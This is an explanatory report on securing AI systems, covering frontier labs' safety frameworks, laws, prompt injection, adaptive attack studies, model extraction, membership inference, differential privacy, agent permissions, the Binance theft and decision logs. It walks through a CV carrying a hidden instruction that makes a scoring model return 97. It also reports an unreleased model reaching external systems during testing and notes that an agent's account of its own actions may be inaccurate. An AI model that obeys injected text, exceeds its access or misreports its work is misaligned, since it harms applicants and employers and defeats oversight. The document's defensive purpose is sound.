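OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its security requirements on a model's capability, so it is harder to tell which attackers it excludes. OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For models with Critical capability, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

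OpenAI reached that point in August 2026, when it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed eleven days later. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing. OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing a new version of the framework. The pause is evidence that a framework can change what a company does, although OpenAI was still working out the safeguards as the model approached the threshold.

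Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds on the company's 2025 approach, which recommended a security level for each critical capability level (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company described these security levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply. They broadly follow RAND's, so level 2 security is not meant to withstand a cybercrime syndicate or a determined insider. Version 3.1 added a stricter "Security Level 2+", which the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts among its main improvements. Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, an additional kind of threshold in certain domains, according to an update to Google DeepMind's (2025) account of version 3.0.

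### What Anthropic loosened and tightened

The largest retreat came in February 2026. Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, including the one from May 2025, had committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with the two columns. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but this promise does not apply in a close race.

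Other changes in 2026 gave outsiders more to examine. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must show an outside reviewer a nearly complete version if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and since April the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from its management, has had to approve them.

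In July, Anthropic stopped promising the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance and now promises it to at least 200 employees. This leaves fewer people to check the company's reasoning but also limits who could leak the report. Anthropic gave the growth of its workforce as one reason for the change, and RAND's advice on insiders also supports limiting access.

### How this differs from ISO/IEC 27001

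Under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation decides for itself how much risk it will accept. An employer that uses a model to screen CVs might conclude that theft of the model would lead to a dispute with its developer and a complaint from the data protection authority, and accept some chance of both. That is sensible as long as the employer bears most of the loss. A frontier developer that reasoned the same way would count its lost sales but not the harm a thief could do to everyone else.

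RAND makes a similar argument about general security frameworks. Organisations that set their own requirements can reach very different ideas of what good security means, which is tolerable until their security affects the public. Fixed levels let outsiders compare companies, but a company may work through the list and neglect a weakness specific to its own systems.

Unlike ISO's approach, company frameworks tie security requirements to a model's capabilities in advance, but each company still chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can revise the resulting requirements. Anthropic has moved partly back toward ISO's approach, since it now considers fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models and asks developers for a strong argument that their safeguards are adequate. Its yearly outside review has the same weakness as an ISO certificate, because it checks whether the company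 followed its main procedures, not whether they produced good security.

### Criticism and the companies' replies

Critics doubt that companies can set their own thresholds fairly. According to the analysis of version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, the new governance section is thin and the framework still relies on internal judgement. The commentary on OpenAI's framework raises concerns about where the thresholds are set, particularly for cyberattacks. In response, OpenAI can cite its board committee, and Anthropic can cite its trust and outside reviewers. Anthropic also concedes that third parties would ideally decide which developers must argue that they are safe and whether their arguments are adequate.

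Critics also object that a company can revise its own promises. Anthropic defends version 3.0 by arguing that a developer who pauses alone may leave the field to others with weaker protections. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected people to be upset by the move away from hard commitments, but pointed out, accurately, that Anthropic had always been able to revise them. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep, but fears that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

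Companies have good reason to keep some security details secret, since a precise account of their defences would help a thief, but withholding evidence makes their claims harder for outsiders to judge. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 and agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But METR saw examples missing from the public version that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in a separate assessment of AI-accelerated research, saying it could speed up other developers.

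### What the law adds

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow risk frameworks, which were previously voluntary. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law does not set a security level, so developers aiming for SL2 and SL4 could both comply. Anthropic handles such duties in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices align with the California law and the EU's code.

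Developers can voluntarily sign the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models, which include adequate cybersecurity. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing, and must protect the weights until they delete or publish them. METR (2025), in a template framework based on the code and California's SB 53, highlights the commitment to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as going beyond best practice. This standard changes as best practice improves, and on paper it is stricter than SB 53's.

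New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's law is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much those audits add will depend on whether auditors test the security of the weights or only check that developers follow their own frameworks.

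## Controlling what a running model accepts, reveals and may do

Even when a model's weight files are secure, the model can do harm through the inputs it accepts, the answers it gives and the actions it takes. Conventional security validates inputs, uses access rights and query limits to control who gets answers, and applies least privilege to restrict what a program may do. Of these controls, input validation transfers least well to language models and least privilege transfers best, so an organisation has to plan for some hostile inputs getting through.

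### Inputs that pass validation

Conventional validation checks that an input has the right format before a program processes it. The employer's web form might accept only PDF and Word files under 5 megabytes, reject a start date with 13 as the month, and scan every upload for malware. These checks stop damaged files and many attacks on the software that opens them. A misleading CV still gets through because its format is valid.

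In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for small changes to an input that change the model's answer. With full access to an image classifier, a program can calculate how making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would affect the answer, then adjust all the pixels in the direction that most helps the attack. Repeating this a few times can change the label while the picture looks the same to a person. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, but anyone who can see the model's scores can replace one word at a time and keep the replacements that help.

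Defences against evasion have a poor record. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. The draft European standard for high-risk systems, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), has a separate clause on what testers should assume the attacker knows. That assumption matters because, in a hiring system, an applicant who never sees a score is a much weaker attacker than a recruiter who sees hundreds.

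In a CV, evasion can look like ordinary self-promotion, and no validation rule separates the two. The employer could extract qualifications, skills and years of experience into fixed fields and score only those. NIST's candidate controls for its predictive AI overlay include a similar one, which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The employer can't restrict the sources, because it wants applications from strangers, but it can restrict the format. The score then leaves out anything a good applicant wrote that doesn't fit the fields.

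### Whether prompt injection resembles SQL injection

SQL injection works because some programs insert a visitor's text directly into a database command. Programmers can search inputs for commands, but the better defence is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then treats the text as a value to store or look up, whatever it contains.

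NIST compares the search method used in screening for system commands, under control SI-03(08), to that used in detecting SQL injection. It wants organisations to detect even commands that could never run, because an attacker may submit them to study the system's response and refine a later attempt.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls it dangerous to compare the two attacks. A parameterised query works because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no enforced boundary between, for example, the operator's prompt and a job applicant's CV. An equivalent defence would therefore have no such distinction to rely on, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever find one. Searching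 for known phrases doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different systems. NIST's outline covers predictive AI. If a program turns each CV into numbers and feeds them to a scoring formula, it treats an instruction to give the top score like any other text. A command in the CV could still harm the database or the software that opens the file. The SQL comparison is sound for those risks, but it fails when a language model reads the text.

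The employer's database and file-reading software need the checks that NIST describes, but its language model needs protection that those checks can't give. NIST's recruitment use case does not specify what type of model does the scanning, so an organisation that used a language model could follow the outline fully and still overestimate its protection.

Both sources see value in noticing failed attempts. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so failed tool calls are an early warning. An employer that finds a hidden instruction in one CV should therefore discard that CV and look for others like it.

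### Tests with attackers who adapt

Developers can make prompt injection harder by marking untrusted text, training models to ignore instructions in it, or checking it with a detector first. How well these measures appear to work depends heavily on whether testers adapt their attacks to them.

In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) tested a customer service chatbot with 50 hostile prompts, each run three times. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 15% after they removed markup from retrieved documents and put customers' emails inside labelled tags. But they used a fixed set of prompts and did not rewrite the failed ones to get round the tags.

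Nasr and colleagues tuned an attack to each of 12 published defences, which ranged from special wording in the prompt to training on known attacks. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. In the original tests, the reported success rates of attacks on most of these defences were near zero, but the tuned attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences, like the chatbot's tags, were meant to keep the model's attention on the trusted text. One marked that text with special symbols, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted content. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and tuned attacks more than 95% of the time.

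*BrowseSafe++* (2026) found the same pattern in seven agents that browse the web. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of 1,024 tasks. When the attacker could revise each injection up to 64 times, the success rates rose to between 31% and 95%.

Figures from a large public competition look much more reassuring. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, but success rates ranged only from 0.5% to 8.5%. The organisers have since repeated the contest, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

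Much of the gap comes from what each study counts. The competition's rate is per attempt, while *BrowseSafe++* counts a task as lost if any of up to 64 attempts succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 64 would succeed 27% of the time. At 8.5% per attempt, at least one would almost always succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, and the two studies used different models and tasks, so this explains the gap only roughly. But it does show why a low success rate per attempt offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

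An applicant has fewer advantages than these testers, who saw the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An applicant sends one CV and waits days for an answer. The applicant could test attacks on the developer's original model if the public can use it, though the employer's fine-tuned version may react differently. A recruitment agency that sends hundreds of CVs can learn from the replies.

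Attackers also have better tools now. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that a more capable model makes a stronger attacker, partly because it is better at disguising a malicious request as a normal step in the task. A defence that held against last year's automated attacks therefore needs retesting.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

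The result is encouraging but narrow. A program can recognise a secret if someone specifies what to look for. It can also block a leaked document or a stray command by checking that the CV model returned a whole number between 0 and 100, but it can't determine whether a score of 97 is deserved.

### What a model's answers reveal

Attackers can also learn from a model's answers without making it misbehave. Model extraction can take very few queries if the model is simple. A scoring formula with 20 weighted features and a constant has 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries that return exact scores are enough to solve for all of them. A language model has billions of weights, too many to solve for this way, so the recruiter with the made-up CVs would train a copy on the scores instead.

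A copy of the employer's model could be used to avoid the licence fee, but the recruiter could also pass it to an agency, which could test versions of a CV in private until one scored well. In its guidance on SC-07(10), the control on preventing exfiltration, NIST warns that leaked information about a model helps attackers develop more sophisticated attacks.

Membership inference works because models often give more confident answers about examples from their training data. For example, a recruiter who wants to know whether a former colleague once applied to the company could submit the colleague's old CV and compare the result with those for similar CVs that were never in the training set. An unusually confident answer suggests that the colleague applied. That fact alone could cause trouble for the colleague if their current employer doesn't know about the application.

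In model inversion, the attacker infers sensitive details from the model's answers. If a recruiter knows most of a past applicant's record but not their previous salary, the recruiter can submit the record with different salaries and see which one produces the most confident answer. The method is less reliable than reading the database, and it sometimes reveals only what is typical of similar people.

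Conventional access rights limit who can query a model but not what an authorised person can infer from its answers. Query limits and less detailed answers reduce what each person can learn, while differential privacy changes how the model is trained.

| Control | Model extraction | Membership inference | Model inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query limits | Slow it down | Have little effect when a few queries are enough | Slow it down |
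| Less detailed answers | Make it need more queries | Hide part of the signal | Hide part of the signal |
| Differential privacy | Offers no real protection | Sets a ceiling on what the attacker can learn | Protects individual records but not general patterns |

ETSI suggests rate limits for outside customers to hinder reverse engineering as well as poisoning, so the same limits would also suit the employer's recruiters. If ten recruiters share the 2,000 CVs a week, each needs about 200 scores. With a cap of 300 a week, a recruiter would need about 33 weeks to collect 10,000 scores, even if every query used a made-up CV. A cap gives far less protection against membership inference, where the attacker may need only a handful of scores.

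Less detailed answers also help, because each one reveals less information. A score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits of information. If the employer shows recruiters only "high", "medium" or "low", each answer carries at most 1.6 bits, about a quarter as much, but recruiters can no longer rank candidates within a band.

ETSI also recommends, in provision 5.2.5-4, that developers check whether outputs let users reverse engineer non-public parts of the model or its training data. NIST advises organisations to base the frequency of such tests on the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the system. Testers should start with what a real insider would know, since extraction works better for an attacker who already has specific information. The employer would therefore give testers a recruiter's account and a few genuine past applications.

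### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a result. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a particular application and the other doesn't. A training method M involves some randomness, so the same data can produce different models. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

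Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Including the application can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At zero, the application has no effect, so the model can learn nothing from it. Larger values allow each record more influence.

The definition implies a limit on membership inference. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's application was in the training set, no attack on the model can raise that estimate above e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

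| ε | Largest change in probability (e^ε) | Highest estimate an attacker can reach from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

Differential privacy bounds the worst case, and real attacks usually achieve less. Still, a claim that a model is differentially private means little without the value of ε, because at ε = 8 the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing.

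To train a model this way, a program limits how far any single example can move the weights in each step, then adds random noise to the combined change. Such methods usually satisfy a slightly weaker definition, which adds a small number, δ (delta), to the right-hand side of the inequality to allow for rare exceptions. The noise makes the model less accurate, and accuracy tends to drop most for unusual records, because the model needs to learn about them from a few examples and the method prevents this. An employer's model could therefore judge candidates with uncommon careers less accurately than before.

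Monthly retraining weakens the guarantee. An application that stays in the training set for a year affects twelve models, and someone who can query all of them learns a little from each. Under the simplest accounting rule, the ε values add up, so twelve models with ε = 1 together have a weaker guarantee of ε = 12. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the total still grows with each model. The guarantee also covers only one record, so for a person who applied three times, ε is up to three times as large.

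NIST lists differential privacy as a candidate control, SI-19(06), but its outline has no AI guidance for it. An organisation that adopts it has to choose ε itself and decide whether to protect an application or a person. The organisation also needs other controls for documents the model looks up while running, since the differential privacy guarantee covers only training data.

### Limiting what an agent may do

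An agent with tools resembles a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that has more rights than the person it serves and can be tricked by that person into misusing them. A programmer can usually repair a conventional confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage. The worst outcome of a successful injection is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

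Least privilege is therefore the conventional control that matters most here. ETSI provision 5.1.2-6 requires that an AI system's permissions on other systems cover only what it needs to function, and that the organisation assess the risks of those permissions. NIST expects an agent's permissions to change over the agent's life, under its least privilege control (AC-06). Specialists surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security priorities, although one of the survey's co-authors helped found a company that sells oversight tools for agents.

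Like the training job, an agent should have its own identity. If it acts through a recruiter's account, it can do everything the recruiter can, including opening past applications, and the employer can't revoke its access without also locking out the recruiter. A separate identity lets the employer limit the agent to reading one job description and one CV and writing one score.

Permissions should also be short-lived. The scoring service could issue the agent a credential that covers a single application and expires after five minutes, so a thief could do little with it. The protection is weaker against an attacker who has taken over the machine that requests credentials, because that attacker can request new ones.

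A person should approve some actions before they happen, such as sending a message, deleting a record or rejecting a candidate. Where an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk, ETSI requires technical measures that make the oversight effective. If the employer invites 200 of its 2,000 weekly applicants and each invitation takes a minute to approve, a recruiter spends a little over three hours a week on approvals, which is manageable. If the agent asked for approval at every step, the recruiter would soon approve requests without reading them.

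Approval also fails if the person sees only the agent's own description of what it is about to do. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final message gave no sign of the attack, and people still succeeded thousands of times. The approval screen should therefore take the recipient and full text from the email program, not from the model's summary.

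The most effective measure is to keep untrusted content away from powerful tools. David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An applicant may only submit an application and receive a reply, so a model that has read a CV should be able to do no more. In practice, one model reads the CV and can return only a score. A separate program acts on the score without ever receiving the CV's text, so instructions in the CV cannot reach the tools even if the first model follows them.

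This separation rules out some useful products. For example, a recruiter might want an assistant that reads an applicant's email, checks the calendar and replies, which requires handling untrusted text and using tools in the same task. David C advises that a language model may not be suitable for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after taking over one of its internal AI tools on the way. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reconstructs the attack from the company's initial report:

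1. In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software, while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues.
2. In September, people posing as company executives put another employee through a fake recruitment process. The coding assignment they sent contained malware. Binance's security software did not detect it, as ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* reports.
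3. On 20 October, the attackers used that employee's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices. One of the devices had permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on the company's servers.
4. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to deploy a container with a malicious script, which launched the attack on the wallets.

Most of the Binance hack was conventional. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, the head of a security company, lists the ordinary parts: a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. He considers the victim's own AI tool the only new element. It may have taken time to establish that the tool was involved, since Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October,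 mentioned a compromised laptop and a container but no AI.

The method the attackers used to hijack the tool is not public. ITPro refers to a flaw in the tool, but Binance's phrase, "compromised internal AI tooling", would fit a stolen login or excessive permissions just as well. Nothing published shows that the attackers used prompt injection, so the case is weak evidence about that attack but better evidence about permissions. However they hijacked the tool, the attackers could use it from one employee's computer to help take over two colleagues' machines, and narrower permissions for the tool would have made that harder.

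The thieves waited nine days, so credentials that expired within hours would have been less useful to them, although attackers who controlled the engineers' devices might have obtained fresh ones. Requiring a second person to approve new containers on the wallet servers could have stopped the last step, even if no one knew about the AI tool. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

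### A CV with hidden instructions

The CV with a hidden sentence in white text, demanding a top score, passes through the employer's system as follows:

1. The web form accepts the file, which is a valid PDF of normal size and contains no malware.
2. A program extracts the text. The colour disappears, and the hidden sentence now looks like every other sentence.
3. The scoring service puts the text between markers, adds it to the system prompt and sends both to the model.
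4. The model follows the hidden sentence and returns 97.
5. A filter confirms that the answer is a whole number between 0 and 100, and the service records it.

The employer is most likely to catch the sentence at the second step. It can turn the page into an image, read the visible words from the image and compare them with the extracted text. Any words that appear only in the extracted text are suspicious. This check finds white text, but an applicant can evade it by making the instruction visible and wording it like part of a personal statement, since staff do not read every CV.

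If the instruction gets through, the harm depends on what the model may do next.

| | The model can only score | The model scores and another program sends a standard invitation | The model can write and send email |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the instruction can cause | An undeserved score | An undeserved interview | Any message to any address, in the employer's name |
| Data that can leave | None | None beyond the standard text | The system prompt, retrieved documents and any application the model can open |
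| Who suffers | The employer and a candidate who loses a place | The same people | Also other applicants, and anyone who trusts the message |
| Whether the employer can undo it | Yes, by correcting the score | Usually, by cancelling the interview | No, once somebody has read the message |

If the model can only score CVs, the damage is limited and an interviewer will probably discover that the candidate is weak. Even so, 20 such CVs a week would take a tenth of the 200 interviews from better candidates. If the model can also send email, a single CV could cause it to reveal other applicants' personal details or send them a convincing request for their bank details from the employer's own address.

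The less harmful attack is also the easier one. In *BrowseSafe++*, injections that only had to change an agent's answer succeeded more often than those that had to change something in an application. The difference was large for the two most resistant models (41% against 8%, and 81% against 29%) but small for the weakest. The employer should therefore expect some false scores whatever it does. It would be unwise to rely on the model not to misuse email when the employer can withhold the email tool.

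The employer can still send invitations automatically. An ordinary program can take the score, wait for a recruiter's approval and send a fixed message to the address the applicant entered in the web form. The model never handles the address or the wording. The program should send all invitations on the same day each week, because an attacker who got an instant reply would learn within minutes which version of a CV had worked.

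## Recording how a decision was reached

A filter can confirm that the CV model returned a whole number between 0 and 100, but it cannot explain why the number was 41 if the applicant asks months later. By then the employer has retrained the model several times and may have reworded its instructions, so any answer has to come from what the employer recorded on the day the model scored the CV.

### What an audit log leaves out

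The employer's conventional audit log records who did what and when. For one CV, it might hold three entries: the web form accepted file 51877 at 09:12 on 3 March, the scoring service called the model at 09:14, and the service wrote a score of 41 to the database a second later. Security staff can use these entries to check whether an intruder used the scoring service's account or somebody changed the score by hand.

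For ordinary software, such a log often helps explain the result too. A programmer can find the version that was running on 3 March and trace the same input through its rules. A learned model has no such rules to read, and its answer depends on things the three entries don't record: the weights in use that day, the system prompt, the job description the system looked up and the text it extracted from the PDF.

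In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed recording this missing context. The provenance of data is where it came from, what happened to it and where it went. Scientists record it so that others can repeat their work. Decision provenance applies the same methods to decisions. It covers the chain of inputs that led to a decision, the decision itself, its later effects and relevant choices made at the design stage.

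### The argument for following the data

Singh and colleagues argue that accountability requires finding out which person or organisation is responsible for an event and who owes whom an explanation. They object to much technical research at the time for seeking this in the model, because a model is often one component in a chain that several organisations run. In their example, a faulty sensor feeds bad readings into a chain of systems and causes disruption so far away that nobody can easily connect the two. Data links the components, so a record of its movements shows which component to examine and who runs it. Legal transparency requirements also usually concern who is involved and what happens to the data, more than how the code works.

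In the recruitment case, a low score could come from the program that extracts text from PDFs, the purchased model, an outdated job description or a recruiter's criteria. An investigator who examined only the model's weights would miss the other three possible causes.

Singh and colleagues propose six uses, which overlap:

- Operators can understand how their system behaves and improve it.
- Organisations can meet legal duties, for example by finding every copy of a person's data when that person asks for erasure.
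- Regulators can audit an organisation, and organisations can check on their suppliers.
- Engineers can trace an error back to its source and forward to everything it affected.
- Courts and companies can establish who is liable, and a company that acted properly can prove it.
- Individuals can see where their data would go before they hand it over.

The system can also use the record to make decisions while it is running. If a batch of CVs comes from a source unlike anything in the training data, the scoring service could send the batch to a recruiter instead of the model.

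Singh and colleagues make this case conceptually and did not build a system to test it. The argument is most convincing for faults with a single location, such as a broken text extractor. A bias that the model learned from thousands of hiring outcomes has no single location, so a complete record of the data's path would only show which training set to study. Singh and colleagues accept this limit and present decision provenance as a way to find where a closer investigation should begin.

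### A record for each decision

A usable record for the employer has eight fields, joined by one decision number and the time of each step.

| Field | What to record | Why a shorter entry is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The original file and the text extracted from it | The model may have received different words from those a person sees on the page |
| Model version | A hash of the weights, and settings such as the amount of randomness | "CV model" refers to twelve sets of weights a year |
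| Prompt version | The full system prompt and chat template | One reworded criterion can move thousands of scores |
| Retrieved documents | The exact passages supplied to the model | Somebody may have edited the job description since |
| Tool calls | Each call, its content and its result | A summary by the model may leave a call out |
| Permissions in force | The agent's identity and its rights at that moment | Today's rights do not show what it could do in March |
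| Output | The model's raw answer and the score after filtering | The service may have rejected the first answer and asked again |
| Human review | Who reviewed the case, what the screen showed, how long they took and what they decided | "Approved" does not show whether anyone read the CV |

Thousands of decisions share the same weights and prompt, so the employer can store each version once and put only its hash in the record of each decision. The employer can also use the hash of the weights to find the source records for that month's training data. The signature on the weights shows that the employer had approved them.

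The last field needs the most care. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It wants to see a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. These details matter legally in Europe, where data protection law allows fully automated decisions with significant effects only on limited grounds. A record showing that one recruiter confirmed 300 rejections in four minutes would be poor evidence that a person made the decisions.

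Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways of capturing these fields. In disclosed capture, developers write the recording into the application, so the record contains only what they thought to include. In observed capture, the operating system or platform records every flow of data between programs, including flows the developers forgot. This produces far more material, much of it hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues expect most organisations to need both. The employer's scoring service could record the prompt and the answer, while the platform records every connection the agent opens. Neither method captures what a recruiter was thinking, so the recruiter has to enter a reason on the review screen.

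### Making later edits visible

Whoever keeps the record may be the one it incriminates. An employer facing a discrimination claim would have a motive to improve an old entry, as would a recruiter who approved rejections unread. Chained hashes make such edits visible. For each new record, the logging program computes

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || record_i),

where H is a cryptographic hash function, || means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h_(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous record. The chain begins from a fixed value, h_0.

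If somebody changes the score in record 500 of a 2,000-record log from 41 to 61, that record's hash changes. Each record's hash is used to calculate the next one, so every later hash changes too. An auditor who recomputes the chain finds that it stops matching the stored hashes at record 500.

A forger who controls the log can get round this by recomputing every hash from 500 onwards, which takes a fraction of a second. The employer therefore has to keep the latest hash somewhere the forger cannot reach, for example by sending it to an outside auditor every evening with the number of records so far. The forger can then escape detection only by altering records added since the last message. The count also exposes the deletion of the most recent records, which checking the chain alone would miss because a shortened chain is still consistent.

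Hash chains do not reveal a record that was false when it was written, or one that was never written. The employer can look for missing records by numbering applications at the web form. If the form issued 2,000 numbers in a week and the log has 1,996 decisions, the employer needs to explain why four applications have no recorded decision.

The log also has to be protected from the system it describes. The scoring service should be able to add records but not change or delete them, and the people who administer the service should not administer the log. Otherwise, an agent that can run commands could erase evidence of its actions, either by mistake or because of an injected instruction. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, recommends treating an agent's account of itself as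 an unverified claim and relying on logs written by the systems it acts on. If the employer's agent could send email, the mail server's list of sent messages would be better evidence than the agent's own report. Mitiga has an interest in selling such monitoring, but the advice is sound because the mail server writes its list without the agent's help.

Control AU-09(02) in NIST's general catalogue calls for keeping audit records on a physically separate system. Only the high baseline includes it, and it is not among the candidate controls in NIST's AI outline. An organisation that started from the moderate baseline and followed the outline could therefore keep an agent's log on the same machine as the agent.

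### What the law and the standards require

The AI Act's record-keeping rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to monitor it. The article sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist, but not for other high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. The biometric systems' logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

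The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

The draft European standard for Article 12 is prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Its enquiry began on 28 May 2026, and CEN forecasts publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the rules apply to recruitment. Providers would decide how much traceability suits their system's purpose and which events to log. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, they would have to keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. Being rejected for a job might count as irreversible harm once another candidate has taken it, although a provider could argue that the applicant can apply elsewhere.

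CEN defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The employer could meet that definition by proving that its approved model was scoring CVs in March, without showing how one applicant came to receive a score of 41.

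| Requirement | Force | What it covers | What it shows about one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Law, from 2 December 2027 for recruitment | Events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring | Depends on the events the provider chose |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft standard | How to choose, store and protect those events | Whether the approved system was running as intended |
| ETSI 5.1.2-3 | Requirement | An audit trail of operation and of the life cycle of models, data sets and prompts | Probably the versions in use |
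| ETSI 5.2.4-3 | Recommendation | Changes to system prompts and other configuration | The instructions in force that day |
| ETSI 5.4.2-1 | Requirement | Actions by the system and its users | When the system acted, and for whom |
| NIST AU-02 | Candidate for the AI overlay | Types of event that the organisation selects | Depends on the selection |
| NIST SA-08(22) | Candidate for the AI overlay | Tracing actions to those responsible for them | Who was responsible |

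None of these requirements guarantees that an outsider could reconstruct a single decision. ETSI's three provisions come closest for a system like the employer's. An investigator with all three records could match the time of a score to the model and prompt in use. But ETSI does not require operators to keep the input or the retrieved documents, or to link them to the output. It also requires an audit trail that covers the management of prompts (5.1.2-3) but only recommends logging changes to them (5.2.4-3). A developer could keep a dated list of prompt versions and claim to satisfy 5.1.2-3.

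NIST's outline lists its two controls but gives no guidance on applying them to AI. NIST may add some, since it plans to study how logging should change for AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that this work could update NIST's log management guidance to cover model life-cycle events, provenance and forensic evidence.

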